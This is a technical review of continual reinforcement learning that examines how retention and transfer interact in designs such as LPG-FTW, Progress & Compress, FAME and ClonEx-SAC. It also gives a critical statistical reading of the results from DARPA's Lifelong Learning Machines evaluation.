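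Early selection can also go wrong, because AMSC computes similarity from experience generated by the blended policy. Once the robot starts using "kitchen first", it collects kitchen data, so the new task looks more like the mug task. AMSC's selections changed little during a task, which Nath and colleagues attribute to finding the right sources early. The first selections on CT28 were good enough to support that explanation, but a wrong choice that reinforced itself would look just as stable. Recomputing similarity from a short run of random actions would distinguish the two explanations.

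Finally, AMSC always reuses something, even when no earlier policy is relevant. It standardises the similarity scores, so .09, .07 and .02 give exactly the same weights as .90, .70 and .20. If the library holds a single policy, that policy gets half the total weight however irrelevant it is. On the second CT28 task, where the only earlier policy came from another family, AMSC's early area was .79, while MOSAIC, which can refuse a source, reached 1.00. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when to reuse nothing to future work. For now, a builder with a simulator can start each task with two copies of the agent, one of them barred from reusing anything, and stop whichever learns more slowly after a fixed share of the training budget.

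## Making retention and transfer work together

The way an agent stores a skill can limit how well it reuses that skill. AMSC's one-bit masks, for example, were enough to reproduce old skills but made the agent worse at learning new tasks. A retention test would not have revealed this problem, and a transfer test would have made the selection rule look faulty even though it had not changed.

The systems view holds that retention and transfer generally depend on each other like this. It makes two claims that an experiment could refute:

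- Storage limits selection. If a builder changes only how the agent stores old knowledge, its transfer to new tasks should change too.
- Transfer changes storage. If a builder changes only what the agent reuses on a new task, what it later stores should change, and with it the agent's performance on old tasks.

If both claims were false for some agent, its builder could improve retention and transfer separately and add up the gains. Combining a store and a reuse mechanism in one agent doesn't confirm either claim.

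### Skills and a controller in Minecraft

In *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft* (2016), Tessler, Givony and colleagues built an agent to fit their three-part definition. The agent has skill networks, a store that holds them, and a controller that determines when to use them.

Each skill network is a DQN that takes the last four game images as input and picks one of six actions, such as moving forward or breaking a block. The researchers trained each network beforehand in its own small room. The store holds either the separate networks or one distilled network that imitates them all. The controller, also a DQN, can take a single action or run a skill until it ends.

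The hardest task has three rooms. The agent must get past obstacles in the first, pick up a block and break a door in the second, and place the block in the third. It receives a small penalty at every step and a reward only after completing the whole task. An agent that chooses single actions has to find a long correct sequence by chance, but one that chooses skills may need only four good decisions.

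When the controller starts a skill at time t and the skill runs for k steps, the controller moves its value estimate towards

y = Σⱼ γʲ rₜ₊ⱼ + γᵏ max Q(sₜ₊ₖ, σ′), with j running from 0 to k − 1.

The sum is the discounted reward collected while the skill ran. The second term is the discounted value of the best next choice σ′, either a skill or a single action, in the state where the skill ended. If a skill earns −0.1 on each of four steps, γ is .9 and the best next choice is worth 5, the target is −.34 + .656 × 5 = 2.94. A single action is the case k = 1, so the controller can compare skills and actions on the same scale.

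In a simpler task with two rooms, a plain DQN succeeded 50% of the time after 39 rounds of training. A skill network that had learned to leave one room succeeded 67.65% of the time with no training on the new task. The full agent reached 73.08% after one round and 76% at the end. Most of its advantage over the DQN therefore came from the stored skill, and the controller added about 8 points. The comparison doesn't count the experience used to train the skill network.

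On the three-room task, the agent with separate skill networks succeeded 85% of the time. Using double DQN, which makes value estimates less optimistic, raised this to 91%, and adding the distilled store raised it to 94%. Without skills, double DQN solved the task only when given extra rewards along the way, and even then it needed much more training.

Distillation made most of the individual skills worse:

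| Skill | Success with its own network | Success after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | 94.6% | 81.5% |
| Pick up | 100% | 99.6% |
| Break | 100% | 78.5% |
| Place | 100% | 78.5% |

If the agent had run each distilled skill once, and failures were independent, it would have finished the three rooms about 50% of the time (.815 × .996 × .785 × .785). But it finished 94% of the time, probably because the controller could retry a failed skill or correct it with single actions. This is a good reason to test the whole agent, since from the skill tests alone we would have expected it to perform poorly. The result does not show that distillation helped, because the gap between 91% and 94% is within the variation across five runs.

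The experiment covers only one direction of the systems view. The controller uses the stored skills but never adds to or changes them, and Tessler and colleagues leave learning and refining skills during a task to future work. They also never measured forgetting over a sequence. The distilled network learned all four skills in a single training run that alternated between the teachers. To add a fifth skill without forgetting the first four, the agent would have to keep the old teachers or protect the distilled network in some other way.

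The paper also compares the agent with five earlier systems in a table of ticks and crosses. The table has two rows under "systems approach", one for handling several tasks and one for transfer. Brunskill and Li's method for discovering options gets ticks in both, but crosses in both rows on retention, which cover memory efficiency and scaling to high dimensions. Other rows, such as the one for transferring skills that last several steps, record design choices rather than results. The table is a fair guide to the designs of 2016 but provides no evidence that any of them makes retention and transfer work together.

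### A shared basis with coefficients for each task

Factored policies join storage and selection more closely. Isele, Rostami and Eaton (2017), in *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance*, describe the form used by PG-ELLA, a method that Bou Ammar and colleagues introduced in 2014. The weights of the policy for task t are

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L s⁽ᵗ⁾.

The columns of L are building blocks that all tasks share, and s⁽ᵗ⁾ specifies how much of each block task t uses. L is the store and s does the selecting. Ideally, the agent would find both by minimising

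(1/T) Σₜ [ loss(L s⁽ᵗ⁾) + μ‖s⁽ᵗ⁾‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖².

The μ term pushes coefficients towards zero, so each task uses only a few blocks, and the λ term keeps the entries of L small.

Suppose the household robot's policy has three weights and L has the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The mug task uses the first column and the keys task uses the second. For the wallet task, coefficients of .5 and .5 would give the policy weights (.5, .5, 1).

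PG-ELLA first learns the wallet task without using L, then looks for coefficients that combine L's columns to reproduce the learned policy. If that policy is (1, 1, 0), the closest policy the two columns can produce is about (.33, .33, .67), which may work badly. The agent can adjust L to fit the new policy better, but L also has to fit the old tasks.

LPG-FTW, the method in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, changes the order:

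1. The robot keeps L fixed and learns the wallet task by adjusting only s. With five columns and a policy of 1,000 weights, it searches over five numbers.
2. It records the resulting policy, along with the slope and curvature of the return around it.
3. It updates L to improve the approximate return on all tasks so far, keeping every task's coefficients fixed.
4. The next task starts with the new L.

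The curvature works like the springs in elastic weight consolidation, except that it holds each old policy L s near its recorded value and lets individual weights move. Step 3 implements the second claim of the systems view. The algorithm multiplies the new task's contribution to the update by the task's coefficients, so the robot stores what it learns in the columns it selects, and the wallet task adds nothing directly to a column it does not use.

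The researchers tested both methods on simulated walking and hopping robots in six sets of 20 or 50 tasks, which varied gravity or the size and mass of body parts. LPG-FTW learned faster than separate training in all six sets and reached higher final performance in five. Writing a task into L never lowered LPG-FTW's performance, but it did lower PG-ELLA's. By the end of the sequence, PG-ELLA had forgotten earlier tasks in all six sets, elastic weight consolidation in five and LPG-FTW in none. On the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, LPG-FTW showed slight forgetting in the 10-task sequence and none in the 48-task sequence. The two methods store knowledge in the same form, so the comparison is good evidence that how an agent learns a task affects how well it can store it, although LPG-FTW also starts L differently and adds a term to the update, which may also have contributed to the results.

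Because the first few tasks have no useful L to draw on, LPG-FTW learns an extra set of weights for each of them to represent what L cannot yet express, and then adds those weights to L as a new column. After these tasks, the number of columns stays fixed, and the robot can learn only policies that combine them. The method also requires the current task's identity and assumes that tasks come from an unchanging distribution.

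Storage does not grow with the number of tasks as long as the agent never trains on an old task again, but it can still be large. The full update uses a table with one row and one column for every entry of L. If L has five columns of 1,000 weights, the table holds 25 million numbers. The researchers suggest approximations that would shrink the table, but did not use them.

Isele and colleagues use the same structure to select knowledge before the agent has any experience of a task. Their method learns a second basis alongside L, so that one set of coefficients reconstructs both a task's policy and its description, such as the mass and length of a pole to balance. For a new task, the agent finds coefficients that reproduce the description and applies them to L to get a policy immediately. This avoids the problem of sparse rewards, but someone has to supply descriptions that capture what matters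 for the policy.

### Fast learners and slow stores

Other designs give learning and storage to separate components. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, use two networks of fixed size, an active column that learns the current task and a knowledge base that stores all of them. The wallet task would go through both:

1. The agent freezes the knowledge base and trains the active column on the wallet task. Small adaptor networks feed the knowledge base's features into the column.
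2. It then freezes the column and trains the knowledge base to reproduce the column's action probabilities. An online version of elastic weight consolidation protects the older skills.
3. Before the next task, it can give the column and adaptors new random weights.

The table shows scores on a new Atari game as a percentage of what a separate network achieves.

| Method | After 1 earlier game | After 3 | After 5 |
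|---|---|---|---|
| Progress & Compress, new weights for each game | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Progress & Compress, weights carried over | 131 | 114 | 101 |
| Fine-tuning | 117 | 117 | 98 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 55 | 53 | 54 |

With new weights and no knowledge base, the column would be learning from scratch, at about 100%, so the extra 28% measures what the knowledge base contributes to transfer. But the figure is almost the same after one game as after five, so a knowledge base that had forgotten some of the games might have helped just as much. The results therefore don't show that retaining every game matters for transfer.

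These scores also come from the active column, before compression. The knowledge base did better than online elastic weight consolidation on several games and about the same or slightly worse on the rest. On 50 alphabets of handwritten characters, the two methods were nearly equal after one pass, at 70.3% and 70.0%. After five passes, Progress & Compress led by 82.8% to 79.2%, so its advantage grew when tasks were repeated. However, Ahn and colleagues found that adaptors do not guarantee transfer.

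Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the agent's value estimates instead of its network:

V(s) = V_permanent(s) + V_transient(s).

The transient part learns quickly and corrects the permanent part for the current task. When the task ends, the agent moves the permanent part slightly towards the combined estimate and resets the transient part. If task changes are unannounced, another version of the method updates the permanent part at fixed intervals and lets the transient part decay.

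Suppose the kitchen doorway is worth 8 when the mug is in the kitchen and 2 when it is in the hall, and the two cases are equally common. The permanent estimate settles around 5. When the mug is in the kitchen, the transient part learns a correction of +3. At the end of that task, with a step size of 0.1, the permanent estimate moves to 5.3 and the correction returns to zero. If the mug then moves to the hall, the agent starts with an error of 3.3. An ordinary learner would start with an error of 6, because its estimate would still be 8.

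Anand and Precup prove that the permanent part converges to the average value across tasks when values are stored in a table and tasks are drawn at random from a fixed set. This average has the lowest expected squared error before any training on a new task, which they equate with the best jumpstart. They also prove that, on average, an ordinary learner eventually moves further from an old task's values than the permanent part does.

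The design ties retention closely to transfer by using one average for both. But that average is a compromise between tasks. An estimate of 5 is wrong for both positions of the mug, and two tasks with opposite values would average to zero. The design therefore doesn't meet Silver and colleagues' requirement that stored knowledge stay accurate for each old task. A good average value also may not produce a good first policy.

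Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two parts should also represent the world differently. The permanent part is a neural network, which generalises broadly, and the transient part is a set of tables. The agent hashes each observation so that similar ones tend to share a bin. A correction mainly changes the entry for the current observation, with a smaller effect on other observations in the same bin.

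In one test, the new agent made image-recognition decisions in which the correct action changed every 100,000 steps without warning. It adapted quickly, but neither the 2023 design with two neural networks nor the tables alone learned a useful policy. In Craftax, a survival game with 22 achievements, the new agent reached a return of 15 within 150 million steps, while the best comparable network without the tables needed more than 200 million. Craftax does not switch between separate tasks, so this result shows faster learning, not better retention of old skills. When to move knowledge into the permanent part, and which knowledge to move, remain open questions.

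*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit choice about whether to reuse stored knowledge. Its method, FAME, has a fast learner for the current task and a meta learner that stores knowledge from all tasks. At the start of a task, the agent briefly tries the meta learner, the previous fast learner and a random policy, then starts learning from whichever earns the most reward. If that is the random policy, the agent reuses neither learner.

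The agent saves the situations and actions from the end of each task, about 1% or 2% of the task's training data. It then trains the meta learner to minimise forgetting, which Sun and colleagues define as

Σₛ μ_old(s) × d(π_new(·|s), π_old(·|s)).

Here d measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and μ_old(s) is how often the old policy visited state s. Weighting by the new policy's visits would miss changes in states it no longer visits. For example, if the robot stopped entering the kitchen, it could forget everything about the kitchen without penalty.

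On sequences of seven tasks drawn from three small video games, FAME had the best average score on each game. When a game returned, FAME chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time. Its forward transfer of .16 only equalled that of a plain DQN with a large store of experience. The 2023 permanent-and-transient agent retained almost nothing, with scores of .39, 0 and 0, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its permanent part. That fits the theory, since an average over three different games is unlikely to suit any of them.

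The results on robot-arm tasks separate retention from transfer more clearly. FAME has two versions, which measure the distance d in different ways.

| Method | Final average | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each task | .093 | .000 | .710 |
| Fine-tuning | .037 | −.265 | .427 |
| PackNet | .491 | −.194 | .000 |
| FAME, KL divergence | .733 | .022 | .073 |
| FAME, Wasserstein distance | .767 | −.003 | .023 |

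FAME had by far the best final average, mainly because of retention, but it learned new tasks no faster than a new network would. Its choice of starting point avoided the harm that fine-tuning caused but produced no gain. FAME also requires known task boundaries and assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions.

### A direct test of the interaction

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest test of whether retention and transfer depend on each other. It uses the SAC algorithm on Continual World, with one component for retention and another for transfer.

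ClonEx-SAC combines a method for retention with one for transfer. For retention, the agent saves 10,000 situations from each task, along with the action probabilities its trained policy gives in them, and later training penalises any drift from those probabilities. For transfer, the agent tries all its old policies at the start of a new task and uses the best one to collect the first 10,000 steps of experience, instead of acting at random.

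Compared with fine-tuning, cloning alone cut forgetting from .75 to .02 and raised forward transfer from .31 to .41 on the ten-task sequence. In experiments with only two tasks, cloning the policy had no effect on transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that over longer sequences the agent accumulates knowledge it can draw on, and that cloning may also encourage more general features.

The next table shows forward transfer on the 20-task sequence, which runs through the ten tasks twice. The L2 penalty discourages changes to all weights equally.

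| Retention method | Random exploration | Exploration with the best old policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning) | .20 | .21 | .01 |
| Cloning | .36 | .54 | .18 |
| PackNet | .18 | .23 | .05 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −.14 | .28 | .42 |
| L2 penalty | −.56 | −.02 | .54 |

The first two rows supply the four versions needed to calculate an interaction:

.54 − .36 − .21 + .20 = .17.

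Reusing old policies gained an agent .18 if it had kept them and almost nothing if it had forgotten them. A builder who tested exploration only with fine-tuning would have discarded a useful component. On the ten-task sequence, where no task repeats, the same calculation gives only .02, so most of the interaction appeared when tasks returned.

The other rows show that a large interaction does not guarantee good transfer. The interaction is .41 for elastic weight consolidation, but the penalty had made transfer so poor that better exploration had more room to improve it. The resulting transfer of .28 is still only about half that of ClonEx-SAC. PackNet keeps old policies intact but gained little from exploring with them, possibly because its frozen weights leave later tasks too little capacity to use the better data.

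Having old policies to choose from mattered more than choosing carefully among them. With cloning, picking an old policy at random for each exploration episode gave a transfer of .51, close to the .54 from picking the best. Always using the most recent policy gave only .40. These results support combining retention with reuse, but give little support for elaborate selection.

The form of storage mattered a great deal. Another agent kept all its past experience and continued ordinary SAC training on it. Its forgetting on ten tasks was .03, about the same as with cloning, but its forward transfer was −1.13 and its final success was only .27, compared with .84 with cloning. Its forgetting was low partly because it had learned so little. Comparing the two forms of storage on forgetting alone would have shown almost no difference.

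Protecting what an agent has learned can also hurt it. SAC has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. Preserving the old critic as well as the old actor lowered performance unless the penalty was slight. In the experiments with two tasks, however, the critic was the most useful part to carry into a new task. The best approach was to start from the old critic and let it change freely.

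Those experiments also show a limit of the systems view. Carrying over the actor, the critic and the exploration policy separately gave average transfers of .06, .20 and .09. Carrying over all three together gave .35, exactly the sum. Researchers therefore need to measure interaction for each pair of components rather than assume it is a general property of agents.

ClonEx-SAC finished the 20 tasks with 87% success, compared with 80% for PackNet. Its result depends on the tasks, since ClonEx transferred badly on Ahn and colleagues' hard sequence. The method also needs known task boundaries and a separate output layer for each task.

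### Ten properties in one agent

Meinert and colleagues extend the systems view from two abilities to ten. They call the abilities desiderata and argue that the long-term aim should be to combine all of them in one agent:

1. Learn online in one uninterrupted life, without resets or information about task boundaries.
2. Keep useful skills while remaining able to learn and revise.
3. Work within fixed limits on memory and computation.
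4. Spend little computation on simple problems and more on complex ones.
5. Control what its sensors observe.
6. Remember over long periods, and connect results to much earlier actions.
7. Learn reusable knowledge before any reward depends on it.
8. Predict the consequences of actions, including how uncertain they are.
9. Weigh delays, risks and competing goals.
10. Build plans from smaller plans and pursue several at once.

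Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten, and their review explains how two of the designs above fall short. The 2023 permanent-and-transient agent met all three parts of the first condition in Jelly Bean World, but they count its experiments as only partial evidence for the second. Wołczyk and colleagues' agent retained and transferred well, but it was told when tasks changed and kept data from the old ones.

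Five of the nine authors work at FractalBrain, a London company that may have a commercial interest in how the field defines success. The list should be judged on its reasoning, but it is one group's opinion, as the authors say.

One objection to this list of ten desiderata is that it may describe an agent nobody can build. Schwarz and colleagues named five desiderata in 2018, and a later review named seven. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge a "mild inflation" but deny setting an impossible target. They say that the lists differ in scope and detail, that an agent might learn continually without meeting all ten desiderata, and that the ten are not separate pass/fail tests. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a guide to design, but it weakens the headline finding, because the absence of an agent that meets all ten is no evidence that existing agents fail at lifelong learning.

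Testing is the harder problem. Meinert and colleagues do not assume that each property has a single numerical measure, and testing some properties, such as the use of computation, requires access to the agent's internals. Interactions are even harder to test. Leaving out the first property, which describes the trial more than the agent, switching the other nine on and off in every combination would take 512 versions of the agent, compared with four for two components.

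A builder can make the list manageable by deciding before the trial which properties the agent's job requires, and stating which ones the trial leaves out. A robot that works alone in one house may never need to coordinate plans with other agents, but it will certainly have a memory limit. The interactions to test first are between required properties that compete for the same resource, as long-term memory and the capacity to learn new tasks do.

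## Judging whole systems: the DARPA evaluation

The evaluators in DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme had to judge whole agents with many interacting parts. One agent had 11 components, too many to test in every combination. The evaluators instead scored every system on the same five measures, and the teams changed a few components at a time to see the effect on the scores.

Baker and colleagues published the results in 2023. The results are now out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the evaluation is still a useful example of how to judge an agent, partly because some of its conclusions don't hold up.

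### Five teams and one test

| Team leader | Simulated world | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat, realistic homes | Searched for household objects, or classified them |
| Teledyne | AirSim, a drone simulator | Classified emergency vehicles and traffic equipment |
| HRL Laboratories | CARLA, a driving simulator | Drove a car and a motorcycle |
| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer and the simpler Roundworld | Identified targets, avoided obstacles and gathered resources |
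| SRI International | StarCraft II, a strategy game | Fought enemies and collected minerals |

The evaluators tested the systems at three stages, labelled M12, M15 and M18, to find each system's strengths and weaknesses, not to rank the teams.

A system passed on a score if its average was significantly above the pass mark, which was 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for the other four. Baker and colleagues checked this with a one-tailed t-test, based on

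t = (average − pass mark) / (standard deviation / √number of lifetimes).

For example, the driving agent's relative performance averaged 2.49 over 33 lifetimes with long blocks, with a standard deviation of 1.31. That gives a t of about 6.5, far too large to be luck. Its maintenance averaged −0.24 with a standard deviation of 5.73, which gives a t of about −0.2, so the agent failed on that measure.

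### What passed

Of the 18 configurations, 3 passed the test for maintenance and 13 passed the test for forward transfer. The total number of passes is less clear, because the paper's text gives 52 of 90 and a table caption gives 45 of 85. Both figures remain in Baker and colleagues' journal version. Counting the individual results that are significant at the 5% level gives 49 of 90. Removing any one configuration with four passes from that count would give 45 of 85, so the caption may describe an earlier table with one fewer row.

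The published p-values are also easy to misread. In 11 of the University of Pennsylvania's results, a small p-value accompanies a negative t, so the system was significantly below the pass mark. Counting passes from the p-values alone would give 60, wrongly including these 11.

Four of the 18 configurations did classification and no reinforcement learning. Separating them changes the picture:

| Score | Passes in reinforcement learning (of 14) | Passes in classification (of 4) |
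|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 1 | 2 |
| Forward transfer | 11 | 2 |
| Backward transfer | 8 | 1 |
| Relative performance | 6 | 4 |
| Sample efficiency | 10 | 4 |

These 14 configurations came from only four teams, and several were older or deliberately altered versions of the same agent. Counting only each agent's latest full version leaves seven configurations. All seven passed the forward transfer criterion, and one passed the maintenance criterion.

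That one was Argonne's agent in Roundworld, which had a maintenance score of 15. The same learning algorithm scored −4 in L2Explorer, where the tasks were the same but the objects and images were more complex. An agent's result therefore applies only to the kind of world in which it was tested.

The passes on forward transfer are weaker evidence than they seem. SRI's team expected a good jumpstart even from an ordinary learner, because four of its six StarCraft tasks involved combat. Sur and colleagues later measured an ordinary learner's forward transfer at 1.19, compared with 1.42 for the lifelong agent. Ratios exaggerate gains from a very low start, so the driving agent's score of about 10 is less impressive than it looks.

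### Is perfection too strict a pass mark?

The pass marks require perfect memory and perfect transfer. Baker and colleagues chose fixed marks because nobody knew how well an agent could do on a given sequence of tasks, and because a fixed mark at least means the same thing in every simulator.

To pass the maintenance test reliably, an agent must get better at old tasks while it is learning other ones. An agent that forgets nothing and improves on nothing has a true average maintenance score of 0, so it would score significantly above 0 only about one time in 20.

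Failing the test therefore does not prove forgetting. Of the 14 reinforcement-learning configurations, one passed on maintenance and 13 failed. Nine of the 13 scored significantly below 0, so they did forget. The other four were too close to 0 to tell, given the variation between lifetimes.

A better test would start from the largest loss that the agent's user can accept. Suppose that this is 3 points on the suite's 100-point scale. The driving agent's maintenance with long blocks has a lower 95% confidence limit of

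−0.24 − 1.69 × 5.73 / √33 = −1.9,

so it passes. With short, repeated blocks the limit is −3.2, and it narrowly fails. The user has to choose the acceptable loss before the trial, since almost any agent could pass with a limit chosen afterwards.

### Why protecting half-learned skills hurts

HRL's agent, STELLAR, learned to drive a car, a motorcycle, and a motorcycle in the opposite lane, each under two sets of conditions. It earned reward for speed and progress within its lane and lost reward for collisions. One of its 11 components penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, much as elastic weight consolidation does.

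The agent's relative performance was 2.49 with one long block per task and 1.85 with three short ones. The HRL team suspected that the penalty was protecting skills too early. Suppose the household robot finds the mug in only 40% of searches by the end of a short block. The penalty then pulls the robot's weights towards that poor policy, which makes it harder for the robot to improve when the mug task returns. One long block reduces this problem because the robot has a good policy by the time the protection starts.

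The team predicted that weaker protection would help, then cut its strength to 10% and repeated 15 lifetimes with the same task sequences:

| Score | Full protection | 10% protection |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −2.73 | 0.26 |
| Forward transfer | 9.96 | 9.52 |
| Backward transfer | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Relative performance | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| Sample efficiency | 7.07 | 3.23 |

The gain in relative performance was significant (p = .022), and the gain in maintenance was nearly significant (p = .055). This is a good component test because the team stated its hypothesis first, changed one setting and matched the lifetimes. But the team compared five scores, and only the fall in sample efficiency (p = .0026) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

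The fall in sample efficiency may not be a real loss, because the score can be higher for an agent that stops improving early, at a low peak. Weaker protection could have lowered the score by letting the driving agent improve for longer. Separate figures for peak performance and the time taken to reach it would show whether this happened.

The HRL team proposes to remedy this by making the strength of protection depend on how well the agent has learned the task. A builder can do this by starting consolidation only after the agent reaches a minimum success rate.

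### The StarCraft agent's wake and sleep

SRI's agent separates learning from storage, as Progress & Compress does, but it rehearses with invented examples. It alternates between two phases:

1. While awake, a "wake policy" learns the current task by ordinary reinforcement learning. A second network, the "sleep policy", holds the skills from earlier tasks and at first chooses most of the actions. Its share starts above 80% and falls below 20% by halfway through the phase.
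2. The agent stores the situations it meets, together with the wake policy's action probabilities.
3. During sleep, a generator produces examples that resemble earlier experience, and the old sleep policy labels them with the actions it would take.
4. The sleep policy and the generator then train on the invented examples and the new experience together.

The agent does not know which task it faces or when the task changes. *Model-Free Generative Replay for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Daniels, Raghavan and colleagues, 2022) compares three forms of the generator, and the versions from M12 to M18 differ mainly in which form they use. The last and best form, "hidden replay", generates the network's internal features instead of whole game images. Features are easier to generate, but their meaning can drift as the network changes, so the agent also keeps a small random sample of real experience.

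The design grew out of the "eigentask", which Raghavan and colleagues define as a skill paired with a generator of situations where it applies. The agent can select a skill by checking which generator best accounts for what it sees. In one test, the method wrongly grouped a navigation task with combat tasks, and the combat skill slowed learning. Giving the new policy more control early on fixed this. In these tests, they supplied the skills by hand from policies they had already trained, so the complete cycle of waking and sleeping came later.

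The most striking component test compared two ways of deciding when the agent should sleep. The M15 version slept on a fixed schedule and had a maintenance score of −5.68. When the agent instead slept after detecting a change in its observations, the score rose to −0.53. Baker and colleagues call this improvement significant, but they label the figures beside the two scores, 2.13 and 4.49, as standard errors. If that label is right, the difference is only about one standard error.

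Sur and colleagues repeated the test with the hidden-replay version on a sequence of six tasks, with one block per task. Final reward is the agent's reward on all six tasks at the end of the sequence, as a fraction of what single-task experts achieve.

| Version | Maintenance | Relative performance | Final reward | Seconds per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −3.41 | 1.14 | .64 | 12,491 |
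| Hidden replay | −3.05 | 1.17 | .80 | 32,284 |
| Hidden replay with change detection | −2.23 | 1.08 | .72 | 28,545 |
| Hidden replay with compressed memory | −0.15 | .77 | .56 | 41,688 |

Change detection helped much less here, and final reward fell. The component's value evidently depends on the rest of the agent, so builders should repeat such tests after changing the base system.

Maintenance scores can mislead, as the last row shows. Compression shrinks each stored pixel from 96 bits to 8, so the agent can keep more experience. Compression brought maintenance close to 0, but the agent using it had the lowest final reward of the four. It probably had less to forget because it had learned less. Ordinary reinforcement learning and hidden replay had almost the same maintenance but very different final rewards.

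Replay didn't always help, either. When two tasks alternated, ordinary reinforcement learning finished with .90 of the experts' reward and hidden replay with .82.

### The household and drone systems

The University of Pennsylvania's agent searched simulated homes for objects such as chairs and sinks. It went through three versions:

| Version | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
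|---|---|---|---|---|
| M12: extra reward generated by the agent itself | −60.1 | .89 | .75 | .66 |
| M15: LPG-FTW, which builds policies from shared parts | −14.0 | 1.95 | .75 | 1.88 |
| M18: LPG-FTW with further design and tuning | 4.4 | 3.11 | .88 | .83 |

The team had expected the extra reward in M12 to improve transfer and speed up learning. The scores showed neither benefit and revealed severe forgetting, so the team switched to a method designed to prevent it. This was a sensible use of the suite, although the t-values imply that the M12 result comes from only four lifetimes.

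The table doesn't show which change helped, because M15 replaced the learning algorithm and removed the extra reward at the same time. For M18, the team tuned the agent to improve maintenance, so part of that gain may come from fitting the agent to the test. The resulting maintenance score of 4.4 was not significantly above 0. The agent also still performed worse than single-task experts, unlike in the original LPG-FTW experiments. The team attributes this difference to the harder, more realistic environment.

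The same team compared two classifiers. One learned quickly, with a sample efficiency of 3.40, but had a maintenance score of −20.81. The other had a sample efficiency of 1.61 and a maintenance score of −0.44. The team chose the second because it wanted stable learning for a service robot, a choice that a single overall score would have hidden.

Teledyne's drone system, also a classifier, adjusts how much it learns according to how uncertain it is. Removing its memory-consolidation technique raised maintenance from 0.56 to 1.68 and lowered forward transfer from 11.69 to 10.47. Consolidation therefore helped transfer and slightly reduced maintenance, although one might expect it to help retention. Keeping it was reasonable, because it lowered maintenance by only about 1 point in 100 and maintenance stayed above 0 either way.

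### Do the scores trade off?

Baker and colleagues attribute the gap between 3 passes on maintenance and 13 on forward transfer to the trade-off between stability and plasticity. They also propose a new trade-off between learning quickly, measured by sample efficiency, and learning robustly, measured by maintenance.

Their own Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1, give little support to either. If gaining transfer reduced retention, maintenance and forward transfer should have a clearly negative correlation, but it was 0.06 (p = .60). A simpler explanation for the gap in passes is that the maintenance test requires improvement on old tasks, while a small jumpstart is enough to pass on transfer.

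Maintenance and sample efficiency had a correlation of −0.25 (p = .03), which is in the predicted direction but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in rankings. It was one of ten correlations and would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The main example of the new trade-off is the household agent, whose maintenance rose from M15 to M18 while its sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83. But the 1.88 figure had a standard deviation of 1.96.

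A weak correlation across different systems cannot rule out a trade-off within one of them. The driving agent allows a more direct check. Weakening the protection of its old weights improved maintenance and barely changed forward transfer, a more complicated result than the usual account would predict.

Recent results also suggest that some retention methods harm forward transfer less than others. On one sequence of robot-arm tasks, Sun and colleagues found zero forgetting with both PackNet and CompoNet, a method that composes new policies from old ones. PackNet's forward transfer was −.111, while CompoNet's was −.007, about the same as learning from scratch.

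The strongest correlation in the DARPA results was 0.45, between forward transfer and relative performance, which is expected if a head start makes learning faster. The correlation between maintenance and backward transfer was only 0.33, although both measure changes on old tasks. These correlations are low enough to justify reporting all five scores.

### Recovery and cost

The evaluators originally planned a sixth score, for recovery. They counted how many learning experiences a system needed to regain its earlier performance after a drop, then fitted a line to these counts over the system's lifetime. If a robot needed 40 searches to recover the first time, 30 the second and 20 the third, the slope would be −10, which suggests it was adapting faster.

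Some systems never recovered, so there was no count to use for them. Leaving them out would have removed the worst failures from the score. When performance did rise again, noise made it hard to decide when it had recovered, and fitting a slope to uncertain counts made the noise worse. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend simple scores and a minimum standard in each environment for deciding whether a system has learned a task at all. Their own results included every run, even those in which the system had not learned the task.

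They estimated time overhead only for early versions of the systems. Each learning experience took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long as for a single-task expert. At 2.53 times, an agent that needs half as many experiences as the expert still takes about 27% more time overall.

The StarCraft agent did better. Its phases took 2.6 times as long as those of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it needed about 2 million steps per task, compared with about 10 million for single-task experts. If the experts ran at the speed of the ordinary learner, the lifelong agent would learn a task in about half their time.

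### What evaluators use now

Part of the DARPA suite is still in use. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) applied the suite's forward-transfer and maintenance scores to two language networks, BERT and ALBERT, on a series of small logic tasks. ALBERT learned later tasks faster, but both networks' accuracy on old tasks fell almost to zero after each new one. Keeping the two scores separate was useful because an average would have hidden both the good transfer and the near-total forgetting.

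Reinforcement-learning researchers often use a shorter list. *CRL-VLA* (2026), which trains models that control robots from images and instructions, takes final performance, backward transfer and forward transfer from Continual World and describes them as the standard measures. Sun and colleagues report average performance, forward transfer and forgetting. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* also keeps sample efficiency.

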